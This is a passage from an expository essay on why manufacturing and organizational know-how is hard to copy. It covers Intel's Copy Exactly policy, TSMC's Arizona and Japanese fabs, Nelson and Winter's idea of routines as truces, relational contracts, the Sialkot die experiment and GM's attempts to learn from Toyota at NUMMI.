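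A firm in that position may leave out something essential, such as the length of a hose, or waste money copying something irrelevant. Intel mostly guarded against leaving things out. The speaker at Stanford said all its factories had the same paint and tiles, whereas McDonald advised against spending time and money matching factors that had no effect. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a firm that does not fully understand its process cannot be sure that a factor such as paint, which can give off vapours, has no effect.

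It is safer to get an exact copy working before changing it, unless local conditions clearly rule that out, as when Intel's European plants had to run on a different mains voltage and frequency. A manager who adapts several things at once and then gets poor results cannot tell whether the adaptations are to blame or the copy was faulty to begin with. Exact copying conflicts with the common belief, described by Winter, Szulanski and colleagues in *Reproducing Knowledge*, that a firm ought to adapt each new branch to its surroundings.

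### When does it pay to stop improving?

Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, treat the same problem mathematically. In their model a firm can spend effort on learning to carry out its present recipe, or it can improve the recipe. The difficulty is that a new recipe makes some of the old knowledge obsolete. In simplified notation, knowledge x changes over time as

dx/dt = a·l − b·c,

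where l is the effort put into learning and c is the rate at which the firm changes the recipe. The number a measures how easy the process is to learn, and b how much each change disrupts what people know. Yield rises with x, though by less and less, while changes to the recipe lower the cost of processing each unit.

The firm's profit depends on the cost of a *good* unit, which is the processing cost divided by the yield. Suppose a chip costs $100 to process and the yield is 80 per cent, so each good chip costs $125. A new machine would cut the processing cost to $90, but the yield would drop to 60 per cent while the staff learned to use it, so each good chip would cost $150 during that time. Once the yield was back at 80 per cent, each good chip would cost $112.50, so the change is worth making if the firm will sell enough chips after the recovery. A firm may therefore make more money by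 delaying an improvement, even when the new machine is free.

Terwiesch and Xu work out the most profitable schedule for learning and changing the process over a product's life. A firm that understands the process well at the start should begin changing the recipe at once. One that understands little should leave the recipe alone and concentrate on learning until yields are satisfactory, then start making changes. Waiting is more worthwhile if the process is hard to learn or sensitive to small changes, if the product will sell for only a short time, or if demand rises steeply. In a pilot plant with nothing to sell, the best policy is to learn and change the recipe at a steady pace throughout, which agrees with McDonald's warning about development.

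The model shows that Intel's policy could be rational, not that it was the best available. Most of Intel's competitors knew about Copy Exactly and did not adopt it. One drawback was that a new fab had to buy the same machines as the development plant, and a marketing director at an equipment maker complained that Intel had some of the most outdated equipment in the business. The Intel Foundation paid for part of the research. The model explains why a firm would freeze its recipe, but it has only one plant, so it leaves out the advantage of having a second plant to compare, which helped Intel find the typing error.

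### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC has had to move its processes to a country where it had never made advanced chips. It announced the Arizona project in 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 Mark Liu, then its chairman, postponed this to 2025 because too few workers had the specialized skills to install the equipment. The company sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help. Local construction unions objected, and the two sides reached an agreement that December. According to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026), the fab began mass production in the fourth quarter of 2024, just in time for its original target.

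TSMC had also sent hundreds of American recruits to Taiwan, many of them for a year or more, to learn in fabs that were already running. In 2024 the magazine *Rest of World* reported that about half of the 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan. This movement of people between sites largely fit Nelson and Winter's description of replication. In the magazine's interviews, Americans complained of long hours, rigid hierarchy and discussions in Mandarin that they could not follow, while some Taiwanese colleagues thought the Americans unwilling to do what the job required.

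The public information about yield in Arizona comes from TSMC, and no outsider has audited it. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing someone who had listened to a webinar, that the head of TSMC's American division had put the yield about four percentage points above that of comparable plants in Taiwan. The leaked figure refers to early production. In January 2025 the company's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors only that the yield was comparable to Taiwan's. Neither statement specified which chips the company had compared, and large chips have lower yields than small ones. TSMC had also used this family of processes in Taiwan for years, so the Arizona staff were copying a mature process. If the statements are accurate, comparable yields are still a notable result for a new workforce.

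The plant's finances are public but harder to interpret. The Arizona subsidiary made a profit of NT$16.1 billion (about $514 million) in 2025 and NT$36.1 billion in the first half of 2026, according to 世界新聞網's Chinese-language report *3大優勢助攻 台積美國廠今年獲利衝高* (2026). Yet Taiwan News reported that the subsidiary's profit fell by 99 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2025, to NT$41 million. The staff's skill is unlikely to have dropped and recovered that quickly. Profit also depends on prices, subsidies and the cost of equipping further fabs.

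TSMC's Arizona fab brought in more than NT$40 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, out of about NT$1.2 trillion for the whole company (何, 2026, *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元*). TSMC had reproduced a fab in America, but it still had to send some of the AI chips made there back to Taiwan for packaging, the stage that connects a chip to its surroundings.

### How much of the delay was missing know-how?

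The shortage of skilled installers was partly a shortage of know-how about building a fab, rather than running one. TSMC dealt with it by bringing in people who had done the work before. Other causes had little to do with know-how. Wei said in January 2025 that building in Arizona took at least twice as long as in Taiwan because so many stages needed permits. Yeh Chun-hsien, a Taiwanese minister who visited the site, told Focus Taiwan in 2026 that TSMC was still worried about water, electricity, state regulations and visas. He also said that the "smooth trial run" of the first fab had surprised the company.

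Demand and government support also affected the timetable. In January 2024 TSMC postponed its second Arizona fab from 2026 to 2027 or 2028, and Liu said that the choice of technology depended partly on American incentives. The boom in AI chips then gave the company a reason to hurry. It now expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, and in July 2026 it raised its planned American investment to $265 billion, according to James (2026), *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*. Practice may also help. *Tacit knowledge transfer and spillover learning in ramp-ups* (2019) reports a laboratory experiment in which people carried over some of what they learned in one ramp-up to the next.

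American plants will keep using older processes than the newest ones in Taiwan, but this is weak evidence that the know-how is hard to move. TSMC began volume production of its two-nanometre chips in Taiwan at the end of 2025. A plant it has proposed in Texas would not make them until 2031, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*. The company has not committed to building the Texas plant, and politicians in Taiwan have debated limits on how advanced its foreign fabs may be.

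There is no public sign of a long struggle with yield once the machines in Arizona were running. Nobody outside TSMC can tell how much that depended on the staff from Taiwan. Yields from after most of them had gone home would be a much better test of whether the American staff had learned the routines.

### Kumamoto and Hokkaido

TSMC built its first fab in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, faster than its Arizona plant. Construction began in April 2022, and according to Futu's summary of a company earnings call, the fab was in volume production by the end of 2024. The Arizona plant had taken more than three years. Builders in Kumamoto worked around the clock, and the area already had chip factories and suppliers, including a plant owned by Sony, TSMC's partner in the project.

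A working culture closer to Taiwan's may explain part of the difference, as people sometimes suggest, but the Kumamoto fab also makes much less advanced chips, for products such as cameras and cars, using processes with which TSMC had many years of experience. The second Kumamoto fab will allow a fairer comparison when it opens. According to SemiWiki, Wei expects it to make three-nanometre chips in 2028, a year after the second Arizona fab starts making them.

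Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 with support from the Japanese government, wants to mass-produce two-nanometre chips in Hokkaido in 2027, although it has never run a commercial fab. It has licensed technology from IBM and sent engineers to work beside IBM's researchers in Albany, New York. In July 2025 it announced that it had made its first working two-nanometre transistors in Hokkaido.

Rapidus therefore has a recipe and people who helped to develop it, but the recipe comes from a research line, and there is no high-volume factory to copy. A working transistor is a necessary step, but a commercial factory must make billions of them on each chip, wafer after wafer. If Rapidus reaches high yields on schedule, that will be evidence that expert advice and good equipment can replace a full template. Failure might be due to missing know-how, but it might equally be due to a shortage of money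 or customers.

### Who is able to copy a fab

The results at Intel and TSMC suggest that know-how can be moved from the place where it developed. Both firms reproduced processes that nobody fully understood, and Intel's new plants did so without repeating the original learning. But each firm owned the original it was copying, so it had the template, could require suppliers to deliver the same parts, and could send or train as many people as it needed. A rival with the same money would have had none of these advantages unless the owner agreed to help.

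TSMC seems reluctant to share its routines. In 2026 it discussed using part of Terafab, a fab that Elon Musk plans to build in Texas. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk*, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that different arrangements were possible "but the fab has to be run by TSMC". Musk intends Terafab to run its own facilities, and the two sides had not announced an agreement by late October. Wei may think that nobody else could operate TSMC's process properly, or he may want to keep the process secret.

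With live data from an old fab and a new one, an AI system could probably find mismatches much faster than Intel's auditors did. It would have caught the typing error at once by comparing two files, but it would have detected the mismatch in the cooling hose only if somebody had measured the hose in both plants. A competitor's system would have no measurements from the original fab.

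## What part do motives and unspoken bargains play in a routine?

Copy Exactly would have achieved little if Intel's engineers, who disliked the rule, had quietly kept adjusting the settings. Nelson and Winter's account of jobs and messages explains how members of an organization know what to do, but not why they are willing to do it. They address motives in the chapter after *Skills*, under the heading "routine as truce".

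### The terms of the truce

A truce, in this sense, is a mostly unspoken settlement that lets people with different interests carry out a routine together. While it holds, workers do the usual amount of work, supervisors praise and reprimand them about as often as before, and neither side demands a major change in the terms. People still grumble and squabble, but in predictable ways. Senior executives competing for power and promotion observe a similar truce.

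The terms of a truce can differ a good deal from the official rules. In one of Nelson and Winter's examples, the working day officially runs from nine to five, but people do very little before 9:30 or after 4:45. A department may regularly finish its work days after the deadline, and may judge how urgent a request is by how furious the reminders sound. Colleagues expect this and allow for it, so the firm's output stays steady. Members rarely surprise one another, which is the sign of a truce. Even rule-breaking and sabotage can be part of a routine if colleagues expect and allow for them in the same way.

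The amount of supervision is one of the terms of the unspoken bargain. Some clerks in a shop might ignore the customers if the manager never checked on them, so the manager checks occasionally, and the clerks work as hard as those checks require. A manager who suddenly checked five times as often would change the bargain.

Because the terms are unwritten, people watch one another for signs that someone wants to change them. Suppose a supervisor wants to move a tool rack closer to the line to save everyone a few steps. If the workers suspect that a faster line will come next, they may object, and a supervisor who foresees this may leave the rack where it is. Nelson and Winter write that members may reject a sensible action because others would see it as "provocative". Members may also resist harmless proposals just to show that they are ready to defend their position. As a result, improvements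 that look easy to an outsider may not be made.

### Why following the rules can stop the work

Workers in a dispute sometimes "work to rule" by doing only what the written rules require. This can bring a firm close to a halt, although nobody has gone on strike or disobeyed an order. In Nelson and Winter's account, this happens because everyone has adapted to what colleagues normally do, so when some suddenly return to the official standards, they disrupt the coordination of the rest.

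Suppose forklift drivers are required to do a ten-minute inspection before every trip, but they normally spend one minute checking the two parts that tend to fail. A driver who makes 20 trips a shift would lose three hours by starting to follow the rule (20 × 9 minutes), and everyone waiting for parts would lose time too. Managers can hardly punish the driver for obeying their own rule.

An AI system that learned a plant's procedures only from its manuals would follow every written rule, as employees do when they work to rule. It might carry out an inspection faster than a person, but it would not know which rules the workers all ignore, or which of those they should be following.

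### When is it worth keeping an informal promise?

Economists call such bargains relational contracts, which are informal agreements that each side keeps because it values the future relationship, not because a court would enforce them. In *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, Gibbons and Henderson (2012) argue that many of the practices that make firms successful depend on these agreements, because managers cannot specify in advance everything they want people to do.

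A simple example is Lincoln Electric, which makes arc welders. It pays its workers for each piece they make and adds a bonus for qualities such as dependability and cooperation. Over several decades, the average bonus was about as large as a worker's piece-rate pay. No formula determines the bonus, so managers could pay too little or nothing at all.

Let C be what a firm earns each year if it keeps such a promise and D what it earns in the year it breaks it. P is what it earns in every later year, once the workers have stopped cooperating. Keeping the promise pays if

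D − C < (C − P)/r,

where r is the rate at which the firm discounts future income. The left side is the one-time gain from cheating. The right side is the present value of losing C − P every year from next year on. Rearranging gives r < (C − P)/(D − C).

Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year when it pays the bonus. If it withheld the bonus, it would earn $15 million this year but only $8 million a year afterwards. It would gain $5 million once and then lose $2 million a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the future loss is worth $2 million/0.1, or $20 million, so the firm should pay the bonus. It would gain by withholding it only if the discount rate were above 2/5, or 40 per cent.

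The rate r can be that high because it also reflects the chance that the relationship will end. If the interest rate is i and the relationship has a probability q of ending each year, then r = (1 + i)/(1 − q) − 1. With interest at 10 per cent and a one-in-five chance of closure, r is 37.5 per cent, and the firm still does slightly better by keeping its promise. With a one-in-four chance, r is about 47 per cent, and the firm does better by breaking it. Workers who hear that the plant may close thus have reason to stop relying on the bonus, and the extra effort it supported may disappear before anyone has left or forgotten anything.

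Gibbons and Henderson cite evidence that people respond to these incentives in other settings. In a laboratory experiment by Pedro Dal Bó, people cooperated more when their game was more likely to continue. Between 1960 and 2006, governments were more likely to nationalize foreign-owned oil assets when oil prices were high and breaking their agreements therefore brought in more money. The formula is harder to test inside a firm because Gibbons and Henderson count status, autonomy and a sense of belonging among the payoffs, and these are hard to measure.

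### Being believed and being understood

A rival that wanted to copy Lincoln's bonus would face two obstacles, which Gibbons and Henderson call credibility and clarity. Its workers would have to believe that the managers will keep their promise, and they would have to understand what the promise is. Credibility is hard to achieve at a company with a history of bitter labour disputes, such as General Motors. Clarity would be hard even if everyone were honest, because people cannot easily define a "fair" bonus or a "cooperative" worker without having seen many cases.

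The drug company Merck faced this difficulty with its researchers. From the 1980s, advances in biology let firms design drugs for particular disease mechanisms instead of relying on large-scale trial and error. To keep up with the science, Merck wanted its researchers to publish and attend conferences almost as academics do, but also to produce knowledge that would lead to new drugs. No rule could specify how many papers to write or which conferences to attend. If a scientist published a great deal and her budget did not grow, she might conclude that her manager had broken the agreement, while the manager might think that her laboratory was producing too few candidates for drugs. Other firms were slow to adopt the practice, although the industry largely agreed that it worked.

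Each obstacle makes the other worse. When one side does something unexpected, the other cannot tell whether the first side misunderstood or cheated. Besides their own tasks, both sides have to know how each could break the agreement, how the other would respond, and what everyone stands to gain or lose.

The problem of clarity is a case of the matching limit, since the know-how consists of what people expect of one another. Credibility is a separate problem, because workers can fully understand a promise and still not believe it. An AI system that had studied every bonus Lincoln paid might predict the next one accurately and could explain the scheme in detail to a rival's workers, but they would still have to decide whether to trust the rival's owners with half their pay. If copies of one AI did all the work and had no conflicting interests, credibility might not be a problem.

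### A better way to cut pentagons

Economists have tested the effect of conflicting interests in Sialkot, a city in Pakistan that makes about 30 million soccer balls a year. Workers cut a standard ball's 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels from sheets of artificial leather, using a metal die and a press. Pentagons, unlike hexagons, don't fit together without gaps, so cutters were wasting 20 to 24 per cent of each sheet they used for pentagons. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) describes a new die that packs the pentagons more tightly, so that a cutter could get about 272 from a sheet instead of about 250.

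The new die lowered the material cost of a pentagon by 6.76 per cent at the median firm. Pentagons take up about a third of the material, and material makes up about 45 per cent of the cost of a ball, so the saving is

0.0676 × 0.33 × 0.45 ≈ 0.01,

or 1 per cent of total cost. That is worth having in an industry with profit margins of about 8 per cent. The die slowed cutters down, at least while they were learning, but labour for cutting is so cheap that even doubling the time spent on pentagons would add only 0.15 per cent to costs. The trouble was that the cutters would bear this cost. More than 90 per cent of the firms paid them by the piece, so a slower cutter would earn less while the owner kept the savings on material.

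In May 2012 Atkin and colleagues gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms. Fifteen months later only five had made more than 1,000 balls with it. The most common reason the others gave was that employees resisted it, and some cutters had apparently misled the owners about its benefits. One of the city's largest firms, which had not been given a die, bought 40. It paid its workers a monthly salary plus a performance bonus.

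In September 2013 the researchers randomly divided the 31 firms still in business into two groups. They reminded all the owners of the die's benefits and offered one group another demonstration. At each firm in the other group, they explained the conflict over pay to the owner and offered a cutter $150 and a printer $120, roughly a month's earnings, for showing the owner that they could use the die. Thirteen firms in each group had not yet adopted it. Within six months, five of the 13 in the bonus group had adopted it. None in the comparison group had, though one did later.

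If the bonus had made no difference, the chance of all five adopters being in the bonus group would be about 2 per cent. With so few firms, the size of the effect is uncertain. The owners in the bonus group also received an explanation that the others did not, so the money may not have caused the whole effect. Atkin and colleagues argue that neither a reminder nor help with the cost of adoption can account for the result. Eight of the 13 firms offered the bonus still did not adopt the die, so pay was probably not the only obstacle.

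The owners could have paid the two bonuses themselves, since together they cost $270 and the median firm stood to save about $413 a month. Perhaps the owners had not thought of it, or perhaps changing the pay scheme seemed more trouble than it was worth. Nelson and Winter's account suggests, for example, that an owner who reopens the piece rate for one tool may start an argument about all the others. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

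The owners of the Indian textile mills also seemed to lack information about practices that would have paid for themselves. Atkin and colleagues suggest that conflicts inside a firm may be one reason such information fails to reach the people in charge. An AI system could have worked out the benefit of the new die from geometry, because mathematicians had published the pattern in 1990. But a system that relied on the cutters' reports would have been as badly informed as the owners. Even with the right answer, it would have needed the cutters to use the die.

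### When a big change breaks the truce

People can also avoid conflict by not discussing their disagreements. In *The Anatomy of a Price Cut* (2007), Zbaracki, Levy and Bergen studied an American manufacturer with annual sales of about a billion dollars. The division they observed had more than 8,000 products. They interviewed 27 people and spent over 720 working hours in the field. The marketing group set the list prices, and the sales force then negotiated discounts with individual customers. Each group had a coherent but partial understanding of the market.

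Zbaracki and Bergen (2010), in *When Truces Collapse*, report that small price changes let a company's sales and marketing groups keep their separate interpretations, while major ones brought their hidden conflict into the open. When the market forced the company to make a large price cut, everybody agreed that it was necessary, but carrying it out still provoked a serious dispute because the two groups had to confront differences they had previously left alone. A price change of 10 per cent may therefore require much more than ten times as much management effort as a change of 1 per cent.

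A chief executive's formal authority may not be enough to end such disputes. In 1990 bad property loans brought Citibank close to collapse. According to Euromoney's *Citi's lesson from history*, its core capital had fallen to 3.26 per cent of assets by the end of the year, and regulators were "camped in the boardroom". Kaplan (2015), in *Truce Breaking and Remaking*, studied how the bank's chief executive, John Reed, responded, using his private archives and interviews with other executives. She argues that the bank's routines rested on a shared view of what it should be doing and on a settlement about what it rewarded and punished. This truce had helped cause the crisis, and Reed's first attempts to respond failed. He eventually broke the truce and established new routines that helped the bank survive.

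Kaplan's study covers only one bank, from the perspective of its top management, and the danger of collapse may have changed people's minds as much as anything Reed did. Still, the study suggests that changing a routine takes more than writing a better procedure, even for someone who can order people to follow it.

### Is the truce a testable idea?

One weakness of the truce as an explanation is that a researcher can find one almost anywhere after the fact. If a routine stays the same, the researcher can say that the truce held. If it changes, the researcher can say that the truce broke when there was a fight, or that its terms allowed the change when there wasn't. Lorenz, in *Organisational Routines In the Light of ‘Old’ Evolutionary Economics*, complains that Nelson and Winter gave the subject "a scant five pages" and that later researchers concentrated on knowledge instead. Even Zbaracki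 and Bergen found little existing evidence on how truces work.

People who resist change do not necessarily have conflicting interests, either. The card players who kept using their old plan when another was shorter shared the cost of every move, so neither had anything to gain by keeping it, and they were simply used to it. A manager who sees the same resistance in a factory may blame vested interests when the cause is habit.

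One remedy is to observe the settlement while people are making it. *Artefacts and the Dynamics of Truces in Organizational Routines* does this by following a single case for 33 months. The experiment in Sialkot is a stronger test, because Atkin and colleagues identified in advance who would lose from the new die, changed that group's incentives in some firms, and compared those firms with others. Habit alone would not explain why a month's pay made a difference in firms that had ignored the same die for over a year.

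A piece rate is an explicit term of employment, so cutters can resist a change to protect their wages without having any unspoken understanding with the owner. The experiment is therefore good evidence that conflicting interests can keep a firm from using knowledge it already has, but weaker evidence for the rest of Nelson and Winter's idea, that people refuse harmless changes because of what those changes might signal. To test that, a researcher would have to propose a harmless change and vary only whether it looks like the start of something worse.

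## Why did rivals struggle to copy Toyota when it let them look?

Workers at General Motors had good reason to wonder what a harmless-looking change might lead to. In 1984 the company announced that it wanted teams and joint problem solving in its factories, similar to Toyota's, but a leaked memo then suggested that it planned to use the new union contract to cut jobs. Helper and Henderson (2014) describe this in *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors*, where they try to explain why GM took more than twenty years to adopt Toyota's methods.

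Toyota let outsiders see these methods. By 1999 hundreds of thousands of executives had toured its plants, and GM half-owned a Californian factory that Toyota ran. GM also had ample money, spending over $45 billion on acquisitions and automation between 1980 and 1985, more than Toyota and Honda were then worth together. Yet GM's share of the American market fell from 46 per cent in 1980 to 20 per cent in 2009, the year it went bankrupt.

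### How Toyota's practices depend on one another

In the Toyota Production System, workers make parts only when someone requests them. A worker who needs more plastic bolt covers sends a card, called a kanban, to the one person who supplies them, and that person sends a request to their own supplier. A department that receives no cards stops producing, so little stock builds up.

A worker who sees a defect pulls a cord to call the team leader. The line stops unless somebody pulls the cord again before the next car is due. Adler (1992), in *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'*, quotes a manager at the Californian plant who counted about 100 pulls a day on final assembly and about 30 minutes of stoppages per shift.

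Toyota also specifies each job in great detail. *Decoding the DNA of the Toyota Production System* (Spear and Bowen, 1999) describes a worker in Kentucky who installs the right front seat of a Camry. The job has seven tasks in a fixed order and takes 55 seconds, during which the car passes ten marks on the floor. The fourth task should be finished after 31 seconds, so a worker still doing it at the sixth mark, after 33 seconds, is visibly late. At a typical American plant, some operators put in the front bolts first and others the rear ones, so nobody could easily tell whether the order affected the result.

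At the Californian plant, workers set these standards themselves. They timed one another with a stopwatch, broke the best performance into small steps, tried to improve each step and compared the result with the other shift's. Everyone then had to do the job that way until the team agreed on a better one. GM's old factory on the same site had employed 82 industrial engineers, while the new one had none whose job was to define working methods.

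Supervisors teach problem solving mainly by asking questions, such as how a worker knows that the job is free of defects. Spear and Bowen describe a group at one factory that had cut the time it took to switch a machine between products from 15 minutes to seven and a half. Hajime Ohba, who ran Toyota's support centre for American suppliers, asked why they had missed their five-minute target. They blamed the machine's complexity and the cost of upgrading it. He asked whether the machine needed four bolts or whether two would do. His point was that they had picked a target without predicting how much time each change would save, so they could not learn much from missing it.

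A plant that adopts only one of these practices can end up worse off. Suppose three machines feed an assembly line, and each breaks down for 20 minutes of a 480-minute shift, at different times. With an hour's stock of parts beside each machine, the line keeps running. If a manager who has toured Toyota removes the stock, the line stops for 60 minutes and loses an eighth of its output. Helper and Henderson say that stopping the line for a popular model can lose up to $10,000 in profit a minute, so this could cost up to $600,000 a shift.

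Low stock helps only if people use each stoppage to find out why the machine failed and prevent a repeat. Even Toyota keeps extra stock next to unreliable machines, according to Spear and Bowen. It makes the same person responsible for the machine and the stock, and expects that person to make the machine more reliable and reduce the stock. A visitor who noticed only how little stock most of the plant had could easily miss this practice.

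### NUMMI

General Motors (GM) and Toyota opened a joint venture, New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), in 1984 in a Fremont, California, factory that GM had closed two years earlier. GM wanted to learn Toyota's methods and get a good small car to sell. Toyota wanted experience with American suppliers and unionized workers, and hoped to ease the trade dispute between the United States and Japan. Toyota designed the cars and ran the plant.

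The old factory had been one of GM's worst. About a fifth to a quarter of its workers were absent on a typical day, more than 700 grievances were unresolved when it closed, and strikes and sickouts had shut it down four times. Toyota would have preferred to avoid the union, but GM offered no other site. Over 20 months NUMMI hired 2,200 hourly workers. About 85 per cent of them came from the old plant, including the entire union leadership.

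NUMMI closely copied Toyota's Takaoka plant, which made the Corolla. It sent its first 450 team and group leaders there for three weeks of classes and work on the line, and they then trained the others. Toyota also sent 30 to 35 managers and coordinators to Fremont for three to five years, and a rotating group of 30 to 60 trainers who each stayed three months. One person who helped prepare the American training programme recalls in a Lean Enterprise Institute article that Toyota first had him work on all the major processes at Takaoka.

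In 1986 John Krafcik, a researcher at MIT, compared NUMMI with three other plants. He adjusted the hours of labour per car for differences such as the size of the car, the number of welds and the options fitted. His comparison later grew into an international study of assembly plants, as MacDuffie and Pil (1995) recount in a chapter of *Lean Work*.

| Plant | Hours per car | Adjusted hours per car | Reliability rating |
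|---|---|---|---|
| GM Framingham, 1986 | 40.7 | 30.8 | 2.1–3.0 |
| GM Fremont, 1978 | 43.1 | 29.1 | 2.6–3.0 |
| NUMMI, 1986 | 20.8 | 19.6 | 3.6–3.8 |
| Toyota Takaoka, 1986 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 3.8–4.0 |

The figures come from Adler and the ratings from *Consumer Reports*. Adler prints 48.5 as the adjusted total for the old Fremont plant, but its two components add to 29.1. In about two years, with mostly the same workers, NUMMI closed about 86 per cent of the adjusted gap between the old plant and Takaoka.

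The comparison with Takaoka is more reliable because the two plants made nearly the same car. Toyota was known for designing cars that were easy to build, which may account for some of NUMMI's advantage over GM's plants. Krafcik knew NUMMI well, but he was not a complete outsider because he had worked there as a quality engineer.

Another count from the same research programme, which Helper and Henderson reproduce, found 130 assembly defects per 100 cars at Framingham and 45 at Takaoka. For NUMMI, Adler uses a different measure, the number of problems customers reported in the first 90 days. It was 117 per 100 cars in 1989, compared with an average of 151 for all cars sold in America. It rose to 145 the next year, after a new model and new suppliers arrived, and fell back to 117 in 1991.

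Fear of unemployment may have contributed to these results. Two in five of the workers who had lost their jobs at Fremont were still unemployed at the end of 1983. Some workers told Adler that managers played on their fear of another closure. George Nano, who led the union's bargaining committee, replied that many other plants had closed without improving like this because their management never changed. The hiring tests may also have screened out some difficult workers, though the union challenged only four hiring decisions.

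High productivity did not make the venture profitable. Its cars sold slowly, and by 1991 it had still not broken even.

### How slowly GM carried the lessons to its other plants

GM had few people at NUMMI to learn from it because American regulators, worried about competition, limited how many it could place on the staff. Sixteen managers went for three years, and a liaison office arranged short tours for others. According to Inkpen (2008), in *Knowledge Transfer and International Joint Ventures*, the first managers to return were isolated, moving around a company where others didn't talk about production the way they did.

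One GM vice-president ordered a manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make another plant look the same. The manager saw at once that he could not photograph good relations between the union and management. GM's plant in Van Nuys, California, adopted parts of the system but improved much less than NUMMI, and GM soon closed it. Some factories installed the cord, but supervisors yelled at workers who pulled it.

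At a GM parts plant in Trenton, New Jersey, which Helper visited in 1990, managers had invited suggestions and trained workers to chart the quality of their output. The workers made many suggestions and filled in the charts. But nobody had the job of reading them, and the workers soon went back to their old habits, feeling betrayed.

Plant managers could also refuse to take part. One asked a colleague who had come to explain NUMMI's methods to leave the factory. When asked why the chief executive did not fire such managers, the colleague said that it was a big company and did not work that way. Intel, by contrast, could require every site to follow Copy Exactly, even if its engineers disliked the rule.

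### Explanations for GM's difficulty

GM's early failures fit the simplest explanation, that it copied the tools it could see, as the manager with the camera illustrates. In 1990 *The Machine That Changed the World*, a book based on the MIT research, described how Toyota managed its workers and suppliers as well as its equipment. GM had contributed data to that research and attended its meetings since 1985, so ignorance of this kind seems unlikely to explain another decade or more of slow progress.

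Spear and Bowen argue that the essential part of Toyota's system is four rules that its members follow without stating them. Every job must have specified content, order, timing and result. Each request for parts or help must go directly to a specific person. Each product must follow a simple, fixed path. People must improve the work by testing predictions, at the lowest possible level of the organization and with a teacher's guidance. The system developed over five decades and nobody wrote it down, so Toyota's workers often cannot describe it.

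Spear and Bowen reached these conclusions by studying more than 40 plants over four years, and one of them spent five months on a Toyota team at a supplier. But the rules take only a few lines to write out, so if rivals had struggled only because nobody had stated them, the article should have solved the problem. They argue that managers learn to apply the rules by solving problems under a teacher's questioning, and that the system has moved to new places only where managers were willing to teach this way. Like Polanyi's cyclist, managers would still need practice even with an accurate description.

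Helper and Henderson put more weight on relational contracts. The cord shows why these contracts matter. A worker may leave it alone for fear of punishment or pull it just to get a rest, and a supervisor may help solve the problem or blame whoever pulled the cord. No written contract could cover every case in a plant with more than 500 workstations. The cord improves quality only if workers expect help when they pull it and supervisors expect them to pull it only for real problems.

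The suggestion scheme depends on similar expectations, because a worker who finds a faster method may put a colleague out of a job. NUMMI had promised not to lay anyone off unless its survival was at stake. In 1987 slow sales left it with 264 more workers than it needed. It assigned 100 of them to improvement projects and preparations for a new model, and used the other 164 places to rotate everyone through training. Workers had a reason to believe the promise because NUMMI kept it even when that was expensive.

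GM, by contrast, gave its workers and suppliers little reason to trust it, even if they understood exactly what it was proposing. After heavy losses in 1991, it announced that it would close 21 plants and eliminate 74,000 jobs. Its new head of purchasing demanded large price cuts from suppliers and passed details of their designs to competitors.

GM may also have lacked a strong incentive to change. American carmakers had faced little competition in the 1950s and 1960s, and during the 1970s GM's managers attributed Japanese success to low wages, though Cusumano, in *Manufacturing Innovation*, dates Toyota's productivity lead to the 1960s. While profits were high, it also made sense for GM to keep suppliers at arm's length, because suppliers it could easily replace could not bargain for a share of the profits. These incentives help to explain why GM started late, but they are a less convincing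 explanation for the years after 1991, when the company was losing money and its leaders wanted to change.

These explanations are compatible, and the history of one company cannot show how much each contributed. Dyer and Hatch, cited by Helper and Henderson, provide somewhat better evidence from a study of American suppliers that sold parts to both Toyota and American carmakers. Between 1990 and 1996, the average supplier cut defects by 50 per cent in the parts it made for Toyota, but by only 26 per cent in those for its largest American customer.

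The suppliers evidently knew how to make better parts, so a general lack of skill cannot explain the difference. The difference fits the idea that performance depends on the relationship with the customer, as it did for the drilling rigs in Texas. But Toyota may have given its suppliers more help, or the parts may have differed.

### Where copying worked

NUMMI's rapid success is the strongest evidence that Toyota's know-how was not tied to Japan or to a particular workforce. Toyota later opened its own plants in North America, and by 1999 it was building more than a million vehicles a year there. Spear and Bowen add that Nissan and Honda fell short of Toyota's standards, which would be surprising if Japanese culture were the main cause of Toyota's success.

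Toyota has also taught other firms. Its American support centre, founded in 1992, had given workshops to more than 140 companies and direct help to 80 by the time Spear and Bowen wrote. These numbers don't measure how well the teaching worked, but Spear and Bowen do report that a mattress line at Aisin Seiki, a member of the Toyota group, doubled its productivity between 1986 and 1997 while increasing its range from 200 to 850 styles. Workers there redesigned their own jobs after a leader trained them to test their ideas.

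GM eventually learned too. Inkpen's *Learning Through Alliances* (2005) reports that GM's quality and productivity improved steadily relative to its main rivals over several decades, and that what it learned from NUMMI was a key factor. Inkpen concludes that a company can transfer even poorly understood know-how if it does so systematically. O'Reilly's *New United Motors Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI)* (1998) describes an experienced GM manager who spent several weeks working on NUMMI's assembly line. Helper and Henderson judged in 2014 that GM had begun to rival Toyota's performance only in the previous few years, mainly because managers trained at NUMMI and at Saturn, GM's own experimental car company, had gradually spread through the firm.

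Competitors may not have needed to copy Toyota. Helper and Henderson doubt that its approach was the one best way to make cars, and think GM might have developed a different one. NUMMI closed in 2010, and Tesla took over the factory to build electric cars. Tesla and the Chinese company BYD have since become major carmakers with their own products and production methods. Their growth shows that a newcomer can win customers without first reproducing Toyota's system. But sales depend on batteries, prices and subsidies as well as on how well a factory runs, so this growth doesn't show that the two firms build cars with fewer hours of labour or fewer defects than Toyota.

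### Which of the three limits held GM back?

GM's experience best supports the matching limit. The cord was easy to install but useful only when workers and supervisors had the right expectations of each other. NUMMI could create those expectations quickly because Toyota's people ran the plant and backed up their promises. Elsewhere in GM, people still held the old expectations, with good reason. Part of the obstacle was therefore a lack of credibility rather than a lack of know-how.

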